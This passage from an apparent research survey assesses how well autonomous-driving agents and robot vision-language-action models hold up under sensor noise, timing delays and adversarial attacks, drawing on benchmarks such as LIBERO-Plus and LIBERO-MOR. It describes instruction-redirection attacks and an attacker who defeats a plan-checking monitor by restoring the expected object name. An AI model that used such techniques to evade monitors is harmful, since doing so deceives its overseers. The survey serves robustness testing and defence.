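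| Staying on drivable ground | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

Both driving scores fell by nearly half. The models left the road no more often than before, so collisions account for almost all of the decline. A drop this large over 500 segments is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of the decline is due to weaknesses in the models. The formula favors early collisions, which leave the tested car less time to react, and it doesn't account for whether a good driver could have avoided the crash. The models also planned a new path only twice a second, so a car at 30 mph would travel nearly 7 m between plans.

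The generated images may also have contributed to the gap. UniAD's object detection score was 18.5 on these images, against 37.9 on the original photographs. Both conditions use the same kind of image, so poor image quality can't explain the whole gap, but failing to detect a vehicle matters more when that vehicle is about to cut in.

Training probably matters as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used the same traffic simulator and the same source of recorded drives to train driving agents against hostile traffic. They describe the aim as

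$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi,f),$$

where $\pi$ is the driving agent, $f$ the behaviour of the traffic, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of realistic behaviours and $J$ the agent's expected return, which rises with progress and falls with collisions. In other words, the agent should do as well as possible in the worst realistic traffic. They report that the trained agents drove more safely in both ordinary and hostile traffic, in scenarios held out from training. If the same is true of UniAD and VAD, part of their weakness comes from a lack of such situations in their training data.

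### Why some attacks reach the car

Tracking protected the cars in the STOP-sign tests, but it only compensates for missed detections. It doesn't correct false waypoints, and end-to-end agents don't have a separate tracker.

Rules help if they rely on information that the attacker can't tamper with. The route and the satellite position don't depend on the camera, so a printed pattern doesn't affect them. If the attacker could also falsify the satellite position, a rule that relies on it might steer the car off course. InterFuser's safety controller is less independent because, according to Sahu and colleagues, it uses predictions from the same network that processes the camera images. A disturbance can therefore affect both the planned path and the check on it, which may be why the controller did not protect the car from continuous blur.

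*Sensor fusion* didn't keep Transfuser from crashing, even though its LiDAR data was undisturbed throughout. LiDAR can't show whether a traffic light is red, so it can't replace the camera at a junction. Fusion may still have reduced the damage, but none of these studies tested this by applying the same disturbance to two agents that differed only in whether they had LiDAR.

*Speed* can help or hinder an attack. In the PASS trial the only violations came at 10 mph, while the redesigned attacks of Wang and colleagues worked best on fast cars. The outcome depends on how strong the attack is just before the car has to brake. At 35 mph the car brakes about 20 m from the line, and the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 93% or more of frames between 20 and 35 m. At 25 mph it brakes at about 10 m, and the same attack hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m.

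*Designing the attack for the whole system* made the STOP-sign attacks succeed, and it was also part of the lane-centring attack. It isn't always necessary. The blur that ruined Transfuser's driving was not optimised for any driving agent, but it changed every part of every camera image, while a sticker changes only a small area. A large, crude disturbance can work without being designed for the system, although a person is more likely to notice it.

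Whether an attack succeeds also depends on its goal. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a single pattern was enough to stop a car, but the steering attempts failed even with two larger patterns. An attacker who would accept any kind of failure has more options than one who needs the car to turn left at a particular spot.

### Robust agent or weak attack

A successful attack and a failed one don't carry the same weight. Let $\Delta$ be the set of disturbances that the attacker could use and $\hat\delta$ the one that the tester found. With $J_\delta$ for the probability of success under a disturbance, as in the first section,

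$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta} J_\delta(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\hat\delta}(\pi).$$

The tester measures the right-hand side. If the car fails under $\hat\delta$, its worst case is at least that bad, but a success leaves the worst case unknown.

The STOP-sign experiments by Wang and colleagues show how weak attacks can make a driving system look safer than it is. In the first experiment, the tracker appeared to make the car safe against altered signs. The second experiment used the same car, the same tracker and better-designed versions of two of the same attack methods, and the car ran the sign in most runs. This does not show that the car is helpless, because the redesigned attacks assume complete knowledge of the detector, and Wang and colleagues did not try them on a physical car in motion.

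The number of runs also limits what can be concluded from a failed attack. If an attack causes no violations in ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, again at 95% confidence. Pooling all 30 runs at the three speeds only lowers this limit to nearly 10%. A 10% rate would be a serious danger for a car that passes several STOP signs a day.

Wong and colleagues have better evidence of robustness because, besides testing their own patterns, they set the agent's aim by hand. This gave the agent a worse output than a pattern was likely to cause, and the car still stayed in its lane. A stronger pattern with the same effect on the model would also have failed. Setting the aim by hand avoids the search for the best pattern, which is the part of an attack most likely to go wrong.

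The finding is limited, though, because a constant left turn is the kind of large deviation the rule is meant to catch. The rule does nothing about deviations below its threshold, and the experiment doesn't show how far a series of small ones could move the car. The finding also covers only two spots on the map and an attacker without access to the satellite signal.

With the rules off, the same method leads to a different conclusion about NEAT, that the attack was too weak and a better pattern might have succeeded. The printed pattern could not make the car miss the turn, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the controller. But when they set the aim by hand, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The controller may have smoothed out the pattern's weaker effect, but it did not block a strong and steady one.

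## Robustness tests of learned robot controllers in simulation

Open-source closed-loop robustness tests are much more common for robot arms than for cars. In 2025 and 2026, research groups published at least half a dozen of them for vision-language-action models, mostly using the LIBERO tasks. Models that complete around 95% of these tasks under standard conditions typically lose between a quarter and half of their successes when the scene, the images or the commands change.

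### Why robot arms were easier to test

LIBERO supplies the scenarios, the scoring and the connection to the simulator, which testers of driving agents often have to build themselves. Capable models are also available to download, whereas some well-known driving models lack public code for closed-loop tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models in *LIBERO-MOR* and had to write only an adapter for each. One of the six models tested in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) needed extra training because its developers had released a version for only one of LIBERO's four standard task sets.

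The simulation also takes little computing time. These two studies ran 93,800 and about 196,000 episodes. Ul Haq and colleagues needed half an hour per scenario for their driving tests, and at that rate 93,800 episodes would take more than five years on one computer.

Other groups have built similar tests. VLA-Arena, an open-source framework, has 170 tasks at three levels of difficulty, covering safety, distracting objects, new combinations of tasks and long sequences of actions. But users can choose the level, and *LoopVLA* (2026), which presents a new model, reports results only for the easiest one. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adds moving scenes and people close to the robot.

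### One test episode

Take the LIBERO task "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it", and suppose the tester wants to know what happens when commands reach the arm late. Under the rules of LIBERO-MOR, the episode goes as follows:

1. The test program loads the instruction, the objects and a stored starting layout. It uses the same layout for a second run without the delay.
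2. The simulator renders one image from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist, and reads out the position of the arm.
3. The model receives this information with the instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers that shift, turn, and open or close the gripper.
4. The test program holds back each command by three simulator steps.
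5. The simulator moves the arm, and the program checks whether the bowl is in the drawer and the drawer is closed. If not, the model gets new images from the new position.
6. The episode counts as a success once both conditions hold, and as a failure if they do not hold after 220 steps.

Because of the step limit, a disturbance can cause a failure just by slowing the arm down. The goal check also ignores everything that happens on the way, so a robot that knocks a mug off the table before closing the drawer still passes. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises this kind of scoring in a benchmark of household chores, arguing that the final positions of the objects reveal little about safety and can make a model look better than it is.

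*RedVLA* (2026) counts safety violations separately from task success. It places hazards in LIBERO scenes and reports how often each of six models commits the violation, along with the model's success rates in the hazardous scene and the original one. It also reports how often at least one of several attempts triggers the violation, which is a much higher rate. For example, if a single attempt triggers the violation 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts does so 89% of the time.

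### Seven natural disturbances

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models in *LIBERO-Plus* and released their code and data. They changed one of seven factors at a time and did not design any of the changes to make a particular model fail. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell.

| What changed | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
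| Position or angle of the fixed camera | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Layout of the objects | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Textures of the table and background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The averages hide large differences between models. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, succeeded in 59.7% of episodes when the fixed camera was moved. A variant without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera with better generalisation, but the test did not move that camera, so the full model still had one familiar view. That alone could explain much of the difference.

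Other researchers have repeated parts of this benchmark, which is rare for the driving testbeds. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, ran OpenVLA-OFT on samples of 16 tasks per factor and compared five factors with the published results. Four agreed to within four percentage points, but the fifth, object layout, was 31 points lower. Their comparison did not include lighting or background, where the two sets of published figures differ by 12 and 15 points.

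The sample of tasks explains most of the difference from the published result for the layout. OpenVLA-OFT failed every episode in eight of the 16 tasks and passed every episode in six others. The 240 episodes therefore contained little more information than 16 independent ones would, and repeating each task more often would not have helped much. The standard error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 if all the episodes were independent. With 64 tasks, the difference shrank to 11 points.

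### Success from memory

A model can complete a task under a disturbance without using the information that the disturbance removes. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on one of the four task sets barely changed. When they changed which object the instruction named, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The model's tolerance of reworded instructions therefore does not show that it understood them.

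*LIBERO-VPro* examines the same problem with images. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. Its 12 kinds of visual challenge fall into four groups: missing image information, outdated images, conflicting sources, and changes to the scene itself. It runs each of its 96 settings on a set of tasks, with ten starting configurations per task.

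When the program hid the target object, to varying degrees and at different times, the models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of episodes. Hiding the gripper lowered the success rate much more. *LIBERO-VPro* suggests that the models had learned where the object usually is, and a test with decoys supports this. Adding a decoy of the same colour, shape or function as the target had little effect. But when the program moved the target and put another object in its usual place, even the best model succeeded in only 22% of episodes, and the robots often touched only the decoy.

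In the benchmark's scoring, a higher success rate counts as better for some tests, such as those with missing cameras. For others, such as those that hide the target, the success rate is only diagnostic, because the model may have succeeded from memory. The distinction is sensible, but the benchmark's overall average still combines both kinds of test.

Memory works less well when the task needs different movements. When an object started in an unusual pose, such as a bowl lying upside down, success fell to between 25% and 30%. When the program made the bowl's pose look ambiguous without changing the bowl, the models succeeded 69% to 94% of the time. The models therefore seem to have more trouble adapting their movements than interpreting an unclear image.

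### Old images

Out-of-date images were among the most harmful disturbances in *LIBERO-VPro*. The program supplied old images from one camera and current images from the other. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Type | Undisturbed | Fixed camera stale | Wrist camera stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 97.0 | 37.2 | 10.9 |
| π0 | VLA | 92.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 97.2 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
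| FastWAM | world-action | 98.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 |
| LingBot-VA | world-action | 97.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 |
| LaWAM | world-action | 98.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 |

For five of the six models, performance fell more when the wrist camera was stale. This is plausible because the wrist camera shows the gap between the gripper and the object, which changes fastest. But these figures do not isolate the effect of an ordinary camera delay, because they average over three lengths of delay, frozen images and replays of older images. A frozen image may mislead a model far more than a slightly late one.

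In another test, LingBot-VA received one real camera image at the start and afterwards only the images it had predicted. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and from 98% to 22% on the set with the longest tasks. This is consistent with the theory of compounding errors.

### Paired runs and three strengths

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, every disturbed run has a matching clean run with the same task and starting layout. They used 22 disturbances at three strengths on 40 tasks, with five random seeds. This makes 13,200 disturbed runs per model, plus 200 clean ones. Besides the success rates, they report the share of its clean success that a model keeps. In the notation of the first section this is

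$$R = \frac{J_\delta(\pi)}{J(\pi)}.$$

| Model | Clean success (%) | Disturbed success (%) | Share kept, *R* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA have the same clean success rate but differ by almost eight points under disturbance, so the standard LIBERO score would not distinguish them. On average, covering part of the image reduced success the most, to 33% of the clean rate. Delaying commands reduced it to 48%, and every model got worse as the delay grew. Dropping some commands did less harm than delaying them.

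Averaging across strength levels would hide differences between controllers. Under the strongest motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 2% of its clean success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every level.

That flat curve could indicate a problem with the test. Five of the seven models also kept roughly 60% to 73% of their success whether the instruction contained one distracting clause or three. Even the disturbance that the models tolerated best, extra objects on the table, reduced success by an average of 22% relative to clean runs. By contrast, Trinh and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT lost only half a percentage point under random image noise about twice as strong as the strongest in LIBERO-MOR. When a loss does not grow with the strength of the disturbance, part of it may come from something else that the disturbed runs share, such as a difference in how the program sets them up. Running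 the disturbance code at zero strength would show whether this is the case.

The two models that did not tolerate distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, failed almost completely with a single extra clause. This seems odd for OpenVLA-OFT, which can do some tasks with no instruction. The model may make little use of the instruction's meaning but still be disrupted by text that is longer than its training text or formatted differently.

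#### Which part of the loop is weakest

Benchmark results differ on which kind of disturbance harms learned robot controllers most. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested 17 disturbances of the images, instructions, actions and surroundings, and found the models most fragile when the actions were disturbed. In LIBERO-MOR, the models kept more of their success under disturbed actions (61%) than under disturbed images (55%), instructions (56%) or readings of the arm's position (54%).

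Both rankings depend on how strong the testers made each disturbance. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, three models succeeded in at least 76% of episodes when the noise added to their actions had a standard deviation of 0.1, and in at most 9% when it was 0.5. The strongest action noise in LIBERO-MOR is 0.1, so it does not cover this drop. There is no obvious way to equate an amount of noise in a command with an amount of blur in an image. A ranking would mean more if the testers based each strength on measurements of real cameras and motors.

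### Attacks on the images and instructions

Trinh and colleagues tested the same models under random noise and under attack. The noise had a standard deviation of about 51 out of 255 colour levels. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value in the image by at most 8 levels. They compared a quick attack that took one optimisation step with a stronger one that took ten.

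| Model | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | One-step attack (%) | Ten-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost 7.5 percentage points under the noise but 78 under the ten-step attack, although the attack changed the pixels much less. The one-step attack alone would also have led to the wrong conclusion that OpenVLA-OFT is far more robust than DeepThinkVLA. For RD-VLA, the one-step attack was generated on DeepThinkVLA and then transferred, so the result probably overstates RD-VLA's robustness.

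These attacks change the digital image directly, so they are not evidence that a printed pattern would work. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a patch that covers only part of the camera's view. Their attacker needs access to the model's image and instruction encoders, but not to the rest of the model. They report that the patch causes substantially more failures on LIBERO and that retraining the image encoder on such patches reduces their effect.

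*VLA-Risk*, a benchmark submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, collects attacks on the images and the instructions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), its attacks concern objects, actions or spatial relations, and it contains 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes. That is about 13 episodes per scenario, enough to compare broad types of attack but not to measure a single scenario precisely.

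In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) slightly changed a robot's instruction to make it complete a different task of the attacker's choosing, rather than just fail at the original one. A person would still read the altered instruction as the original task. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine model architectures. They point out that testing on recorded images is not enough to evaluate such an attack, because the model processes the altered instruction again at every decision, together with images that the robot's movements have changed.

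Some benchmarks mix attacks with natural disturbances. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 disturbances, including instructions from an impostor, speech-recognition errors and camera noise. An average over such a list estimates neither performance in ordinary use nor the worst case. The paper's training method improves robustness, but for all three models named in its summary, the largest gains were smaller on disturbances that were not used in training. For π0, the gain was up to 16.5% on familiar disturbances and up to 5.6% on new ones.

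### When an attack raises the success rate

Trinh and colleagues also attacked the public OpenVLA model in SimplerEnv, a different set of simulated tasks. On one task, picking up a Coke can, the model succeeded in only 10% of clean episodes. The one-step attack raised its success rate by 28 percentage points and the ten-step attack by 33.

To see how this can happen, let *J* be the clean success rate, *a* the share of successes that the attack ruins, and *b* the share of failures that it turns into successes. Then

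$$J_\delta - J = (1-J)\,b - J\,a.$$

With *J* = 0.10, the attack can lower success by at most 10 points but could raise it by up to 90. To raise it by 28 points, the attack must turn 31% of the failures into successes if it causes no new failures, or 42% if it turns every success into a failure. With *J* = 0.95, it could raise success by at most 5 points.

An attack could rescue so many episodes if the robot usually fails in the same way. For example, if the gripper always closes slightly to the left of the can, any disturbance that shifts the movement will sometimes bring it to the correct place. An attack that pushes the model away from its usual action may do this more often than random noise, because the usual action is wrong. Trinh and colleagues give the same general explanation, that the attack disrupts a systematic failure. The published success rate for this task is 30% to 60%, which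 suggests that something was already wrong before the attack.

Chance is unlikely to explain this increase. With 60 episodes per condition, the one-step attack raised the number of successes from 6 to about 23. If the episodes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance fewer than one time in a thousand.

Trinh and colleagues left the task out of their comparison, which made a big difference to the result:

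| Average change in success | Without the Coke can | With the Coke can |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | −11 points | −1 point |
| Ten-step attack | −28 points | −13 points |

A single faulty task would have made the weaker attack appear harmless. Dividing by clean success, as LIBERO-MOR does, would make this distortion worse, because the model's success rate under attack on this task is 380% of its clean success rate.

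A benchmark should set the minimum success rate without attacks that a task needs to be included, and should do so before anyone runs the attacks. If testers choose the minimum afterwards, they can drop any task that does not fit their conclusion. They should still report the excluded tasks, and if a model does much worse than its published score, they should first look for an error in the set-up. Paired runs, with and without the attack, let testers count ruined successes and rescued failures separately. A control with random noise of the same size would show whether the rescues depend on the attack or whether any disturbance would have helped.

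### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn by imitating demonstrations, but researchers also test agents that learn by trial and error. Robust Gymnasium, for instance, disturbs these agents' observations, actions or physics. *LIBERO-MOR* includes a physics test for VLAs that changes the mass and friction of objects by up to a factor of two. In this test, the models kept about 70% of the success rate they had without disturbances.

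Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a different kind of test in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). They trained simulated humanoid robots as opponents to defeat another agent in games such as blocking a runner. The opponents could move only their own bodies and could not tamper with the other agent's sensors or software. They won reliably with movements that looked random and clumsy, apparently because the other agent had never learned to deal with them. The hostile traffic in the driving tests is similar, but researchers choose its paths from a list instead of training an opponent.

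One might expect reinforcement learning to make a robot more robust, because the agent experiences the results of its own mistakes. *RobustVLA* (2025), the preprint of the study by Guo and colleagues, uses this argument and the quadratic growth of errors in imitation learning to explain why VLAs cope badly with disturbed actions.

The results of *LIBERO-Plus* show no such benefit for the disturbances it covers. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to a model like OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 72.0% of episodes averaged over the seven factors, compared with 72.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. Training in the standard scene apparently didn't prepare the model for a moved camera. These results don't refute the argument in *RobustVLA*, since *LIBERO-Plus* does not disturb the actions.

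### One simulator and few adaptive attacks

LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-VPro, LIBERO-MOR, RedVLA, STRONG-VLA and the main experiments by Trinh and colleagues all use LIBERO, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. The models were also trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, which may be why so many of them have memorized where objects usually are. A model with more varied training might not have this weakness. VLA-Arena and SimplerEnv offer different tasks, but fewer of the robustness results come from them.

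LIBERO's simulator also waits while the model computes. The delays in LIBERO-MOR are 1, 3 or 5 simulator steps no matter how long the model takes, so a model's slow computation does not lower its score.

Few studies test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. Trinh and colleagues compare their work with five earlier studies and mark none of them as having tested such an attack. Four of the five do study attacks. The fifth, LIBERO-Plus, contains neither attacks nor defences, so the criterion doesn't apply to it.

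An experiment with DeepThinkVLA, a robot controller that writes down a plan before it acts, shows why a monitor should be tested against attackers who know about it. The monitor checked whether the plan matched the instruction. When an attacker replaced the object named in the plan, the monitor raised an alarm in 98.9% of cases. When an attacker who knew about the monitor also put the correct object's name back into the text, the alarm rate fell to 5.5%, slightly below the rate of false alarms without any attack. The robot's success rate dropped by eight percentage points in both cases.

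Trinh and colleagues also report that combining this monitor with a second one, which checks for unusual movements, never raised the robot's success rate under attack. But their scoring made an improvement impossible, because it counted any episode with an alarm as a failure. A monitor can only raise the success rate if the alarm triggers a useful response, such as stopping the arm and trying again with a different camera.

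## Running in real time and with real hardware

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the robot can still stop, and a steering command is useful only if the road still looks roughly as it did in the camera image. Most simulator tests don't check whether either arrives in time, because the simulator waits for the software to finish.

### What a waiting simulator hides

In synchronous mode, the simulator sends the driving agent its sensor data, stops the clock until the agent answers, and then advances the world by a fixed step. An agent that needs 5 seconds per image therefore faces the same test as one that needs 5 ms. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of end-to-end driving models use the CARLA Leaderboard's software, which has worked this way since version 1.0. Sahu and colleagues also used synchronous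 mode, with steps of 50 ms, for their tests with distorted camera images.

On a road, the agent has 50 ms per frame if the camera takes 20 frames a second. A car at 30 mph moves 0.67 m in that time, and 1.3 m in 100 ms. If $\tau$ is the time from the image to the response of the brakes, the stopping distance becomes

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A short delay hardly matters when the car detects a STOP sign early. A car that planned to brake from 30 mph at 3 m/s² can make up for a lost 100 ms by braking at 3.1 m/s², and for a lost second by braking at 5.4 m/s². But if a child steps into the road 20 m ahead, the car needs 15 m to stop even at 6 m/s², which leaves 5 m, or 0.37 s, before it must start braking.

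Many current driving models need more than 50 ms. *AutoMoT* (2026), a VLA for driving, takes 143 ms when it recomputes everything at each step. It takes 63 ms when it reuses its interpretation of the scene from up to a second earlier, which reportedly has little effect on the quality of its plans. *SWIFT* (2026) describes a model that needs 928 ms, in which a car at 30 mph travels 12 m. An asynchronous version, which updates its representation of the world on a second processor, needs 198 ms. Their scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths, are practically equal, at 93.9 for the slower version and 94.0 to 94.2 for the faster one.

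Testers have good reasons to make the simulator wait for the agent. Ji and colleagues avoided CARLA's asynchronous mode because it produces frames without a common clock, which can lose data or crash the test. *CARLA2Real* (2024), a tool that makes CARLA's images look more realistic, also warns that this mode doesn't guarantee that the agent receives synchronised data.

### Scores with the delay included

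A tester can keep CARLA in synchronous mode and still account for delay by making each command take effect late. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the agent's previous command stays in force for another 50 to 200 ms after the agent computes a new one. *SWIFT* tested delayed commands on the Bench2Drive routes, where a 100 ms delay lowered the Driving Score from 80.3 to 75.6 and the success rate from 56.4% to 52.1%. The Driving Score's standard deviation over three random seeds was about half a point or less, so its drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

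Ji and colleagues instead measured how long each decision took. If it takes $t$ seconds and a simulator step lasts $\Delta t = 0.05$ s, the agent skips

$$n = \max\left(0,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor - 1\right)$$

updates and keeps its earlier steering, throttle and brake settings in the meantime. They tested small versions of UniAD and VAD in this way, as well as TCP, one of the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked. For comparison, they also ran UniAD at fixed rates.

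| Model | Timing | Decisions per second | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | fixed | 1 | 32.9 |
| UniAD | fixed | 3 | 35.6 |
| UniAD | fixed | 5 | 33.7 |
| UniAD | fixed | 10 | 37.6 |
| UniAD | fixed | 20 | 39.5 |
| UniAD | fixed | 30 | 40.2 |
| UniAD | measured | 2.3 on average | 30.7 |
| VAD | measured | 9.5 on average | 31.9 |
| TCP | measured | 20 | 42.6 |

VAD scores 42.4 when the simulator waits for it, so running in real time lowered its score by a quarter. TCP's score barely changed, but the formula makes that almost inevitable, because TCP makes 20 decisions a second and *n* is zero at 50 ms per decision.

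Because the formula rounds down, a decision that takes 99 ms carries no penalty. VAD's average of 105 ms is just above that threshold. A graphics card 10% faster would have brought it below, and much of VAD's loss might have disappeared. Ji and colleagues used a server with powerful desktop graphics cards, so their figures don't show how the models would perform on a car's computer.

Ji and colleagues attribute VAD's sensitivity to delay partly to its fast driving. VAD drove 66% faster than the traffic around it, while TCP drove 40% slower.

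UniAD scored lower with measured times than its average speed would suggest, as the fixed-rate results imply a score of about 35 at 2.3 decisions a second. The fixed-rate scores fluctuate by about two points, so chance may account for part of the difference. Ji and colleagues blame occasional very slow frames. When one of UniAD's modules predicts a possible collision, the planner starts an extra calculation that takes more than 150 ms. The longest delays therefore tend to come when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing the module raised the score by 17%, to about 36. In a simulator that waits, the extra calculation causes no delay, so this reason for removing the module would not show up.

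An attack that creates a false obstacle would presumably trigger the extra calculation too, so it could slow the software down as well as mislead it.

Delay doesn't always ruin a system developed in synchronous mode. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) trained a racing agent in a video game that paused for each action. When the game ran in real time, the agent still beat the best human drivers in 69.3% of laps, compared with 7.45% for an agent that had also trained in real time. Training in a simulator that pauses may therefore be sensible even when the final test is in real time.

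Some agents make decisions less often than the simulator advances. According to *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), the public LMDrive agent runs its model on every other step and repeats the previous command in between. In synchronous mode, each new decision still takes effect without delay.

### When the simulator is too slow

A simulator can also be slower than the software it tests. Sato and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system they attacked with a road patch. OpenPilot detects the lane 20 times a second and sends steering commands 100 times a second. The simulator could not render and deliver images fast enough to keep up.

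They therefore disabled the control program's timer and ran five control steps for each image. The simulated car followed each steering command for 10 ms of simulated time, so five commands filled the 50 ms between images.

The modified simulation preserves the order of the steps, the ratio of commands to images, and the limit on how fast the steering can turn. OpenPilot can change the steering angle by at most 0.25° per command, or 1.25° per image. At 45 mph, a single successful image moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm, so the attack has to work on many images in a row. The modified simulation still reproduces the way these small movements add up.

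It doesn't show how long lane detection takes, or what happens when an image arrives late or the gaps between commands vary. This omission probably matters little for the main result, that the patch steers the car out of its lane. The attack uses a patch printed in advance, so it needs no computing time during the drive. It also took about a second or more to succeed in the simulator, and one late image would use up only a small part of that time.

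The timer had to be removed because a controller that runs in real time can behave incorrectly when simulated time runs more slowly. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) gives an example in CARLA, where the control program issued throttle commands at an abnormally high rate in simulated time. After the developers synchronised the two clocks, the throttle commands and the car's feedback matched almost perfectly, one simulation step apart. Without that correction, a tester might have blamed the driving software for an error in the test.

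### Identical runs that end differently

Flakiness, the opposite of a synchronous simulator's regularity, means that repeated runs of the same test give different outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat it as separate from the reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure. They add that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

In synchronous mode, the number of images the agent receives no longer depends on how busy the computer is, but other sources of variation remain. For example, *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* notes that CARLA's standard tool for placing traffic can produce a different number of vehicles from the one the tester asked for.

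In Sato and colleagues' highway simulation, the car's greatest deviation under attack averaged 0.76 m, with a standard deviation of 5 mm across runs. On the simulated local road, it averaged 0.55 m, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. They then replayed an attack ten times in a 2019 Toyota Camry driving past cardboard boxes. The car hit the front of the boxes five times and the side five times. They attribute the difference to randomness in the vehicle's control and to small variations in when OpenPilot and the attack started.

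Such variation weakens paired comparisons. If an undisturbed car crashes in one of ten identical runs, a single crash under attack is poor evidence that the attack works.

It is also hard to make delays both repeatable and realistic. A fixed delay is easy to reproduce, but it leaves out the slow frames that probably hurt UniAD. Measured delays include those frames, but they vary between runs and between computers. *SlackDrive* (2026) suggests a compromise by comparing all methods under the same sequence of changing computer load. Its scoring is less convincing, because a planning step that misses its deadline, which ranges from 130 to 340 ms, counts as zero even if the plan is only 1 ms late and the car is barely moving.

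### Attacks and defences that compute during the drive

Some attacks calculate a new disturbance for each camera image while the system is running. In a simulator that waits, such an attack can take as long as it likes. Suppose the attack needs $t_a$ per image, a defence that cleans the image needs $t_d$, and the driving model needs $t_m$. If they run one after another, they keep up with a camera at 20 frames a second only if

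$$t_a + t_d + t_m \le 50\ \text{ms}.$$

An attack that exceeds this budget either delays the images or applies a disturbance that it calculated for an earlier image. After three frames, a car at 30 mph has moved 2 m, so the disturbance may no longer fit the current image.

Researchers at the University of Exeter worked on this problem from 2022 to 2024. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Detection* that earlier attacks on object detectors mostly used still images or recorded video, which left it unclear whether they would work on a moving robot. Printed patterns were also limited, because their effect depends on the camera's distance and angle, and changing one means reprinting it.

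Wu and colleagues instead altered part of the digital camera image as it passed through ROS, the robot's messaging software, to make the detector report objects that weren't there. The attacker needs to know the detector's internals and be able to alter the robot's messages, which is much more access than a sticker attack requires. Wu and colleagues tested the attack in the Gazebo robot simulator, on a laptop and on a small wheeled robot.

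In component-level tests, the reported success rate was about 90% within roughly 20 optimisation steps. The size of the altered area mattered a great deal in these tests, but its proportions did not.

The attack's twenty steps fit into one 50 ms frame only if each takes no more than 2.5 ms. The attack can also run across several frames, because it carries the disturbance over from one image to the next. At one step per image, it would need about a second. In that time, an indoor robot moving at 0.2 m/s covers 20 cm, but a car at 30 mph covers 13 m. Success on a small robot is therefore weak evidence that the attack would be fast enough against a car.

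A disturbance that works on many images avoids most of this computation, because the attacker can prepare it in advance. Wu's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Practical Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Models*, presents attacks of both kinds on an end-to-end steering model. It also includes a hardware version, in which a device between a USB camera and the computer adds a prepared disturbance to the images. Wu reports that the false detections were more stable than in earlier work and made a tracker much less accurate. Stability matters because a tracker ignores objects that appear for only a frame or two. However, this evaluation used recorded images, so it doesn't show how a vehicle would react.

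Wu and colleagues published the code for the ROS attack and released a toolbox for testing object detectors against attacks computed in real time.

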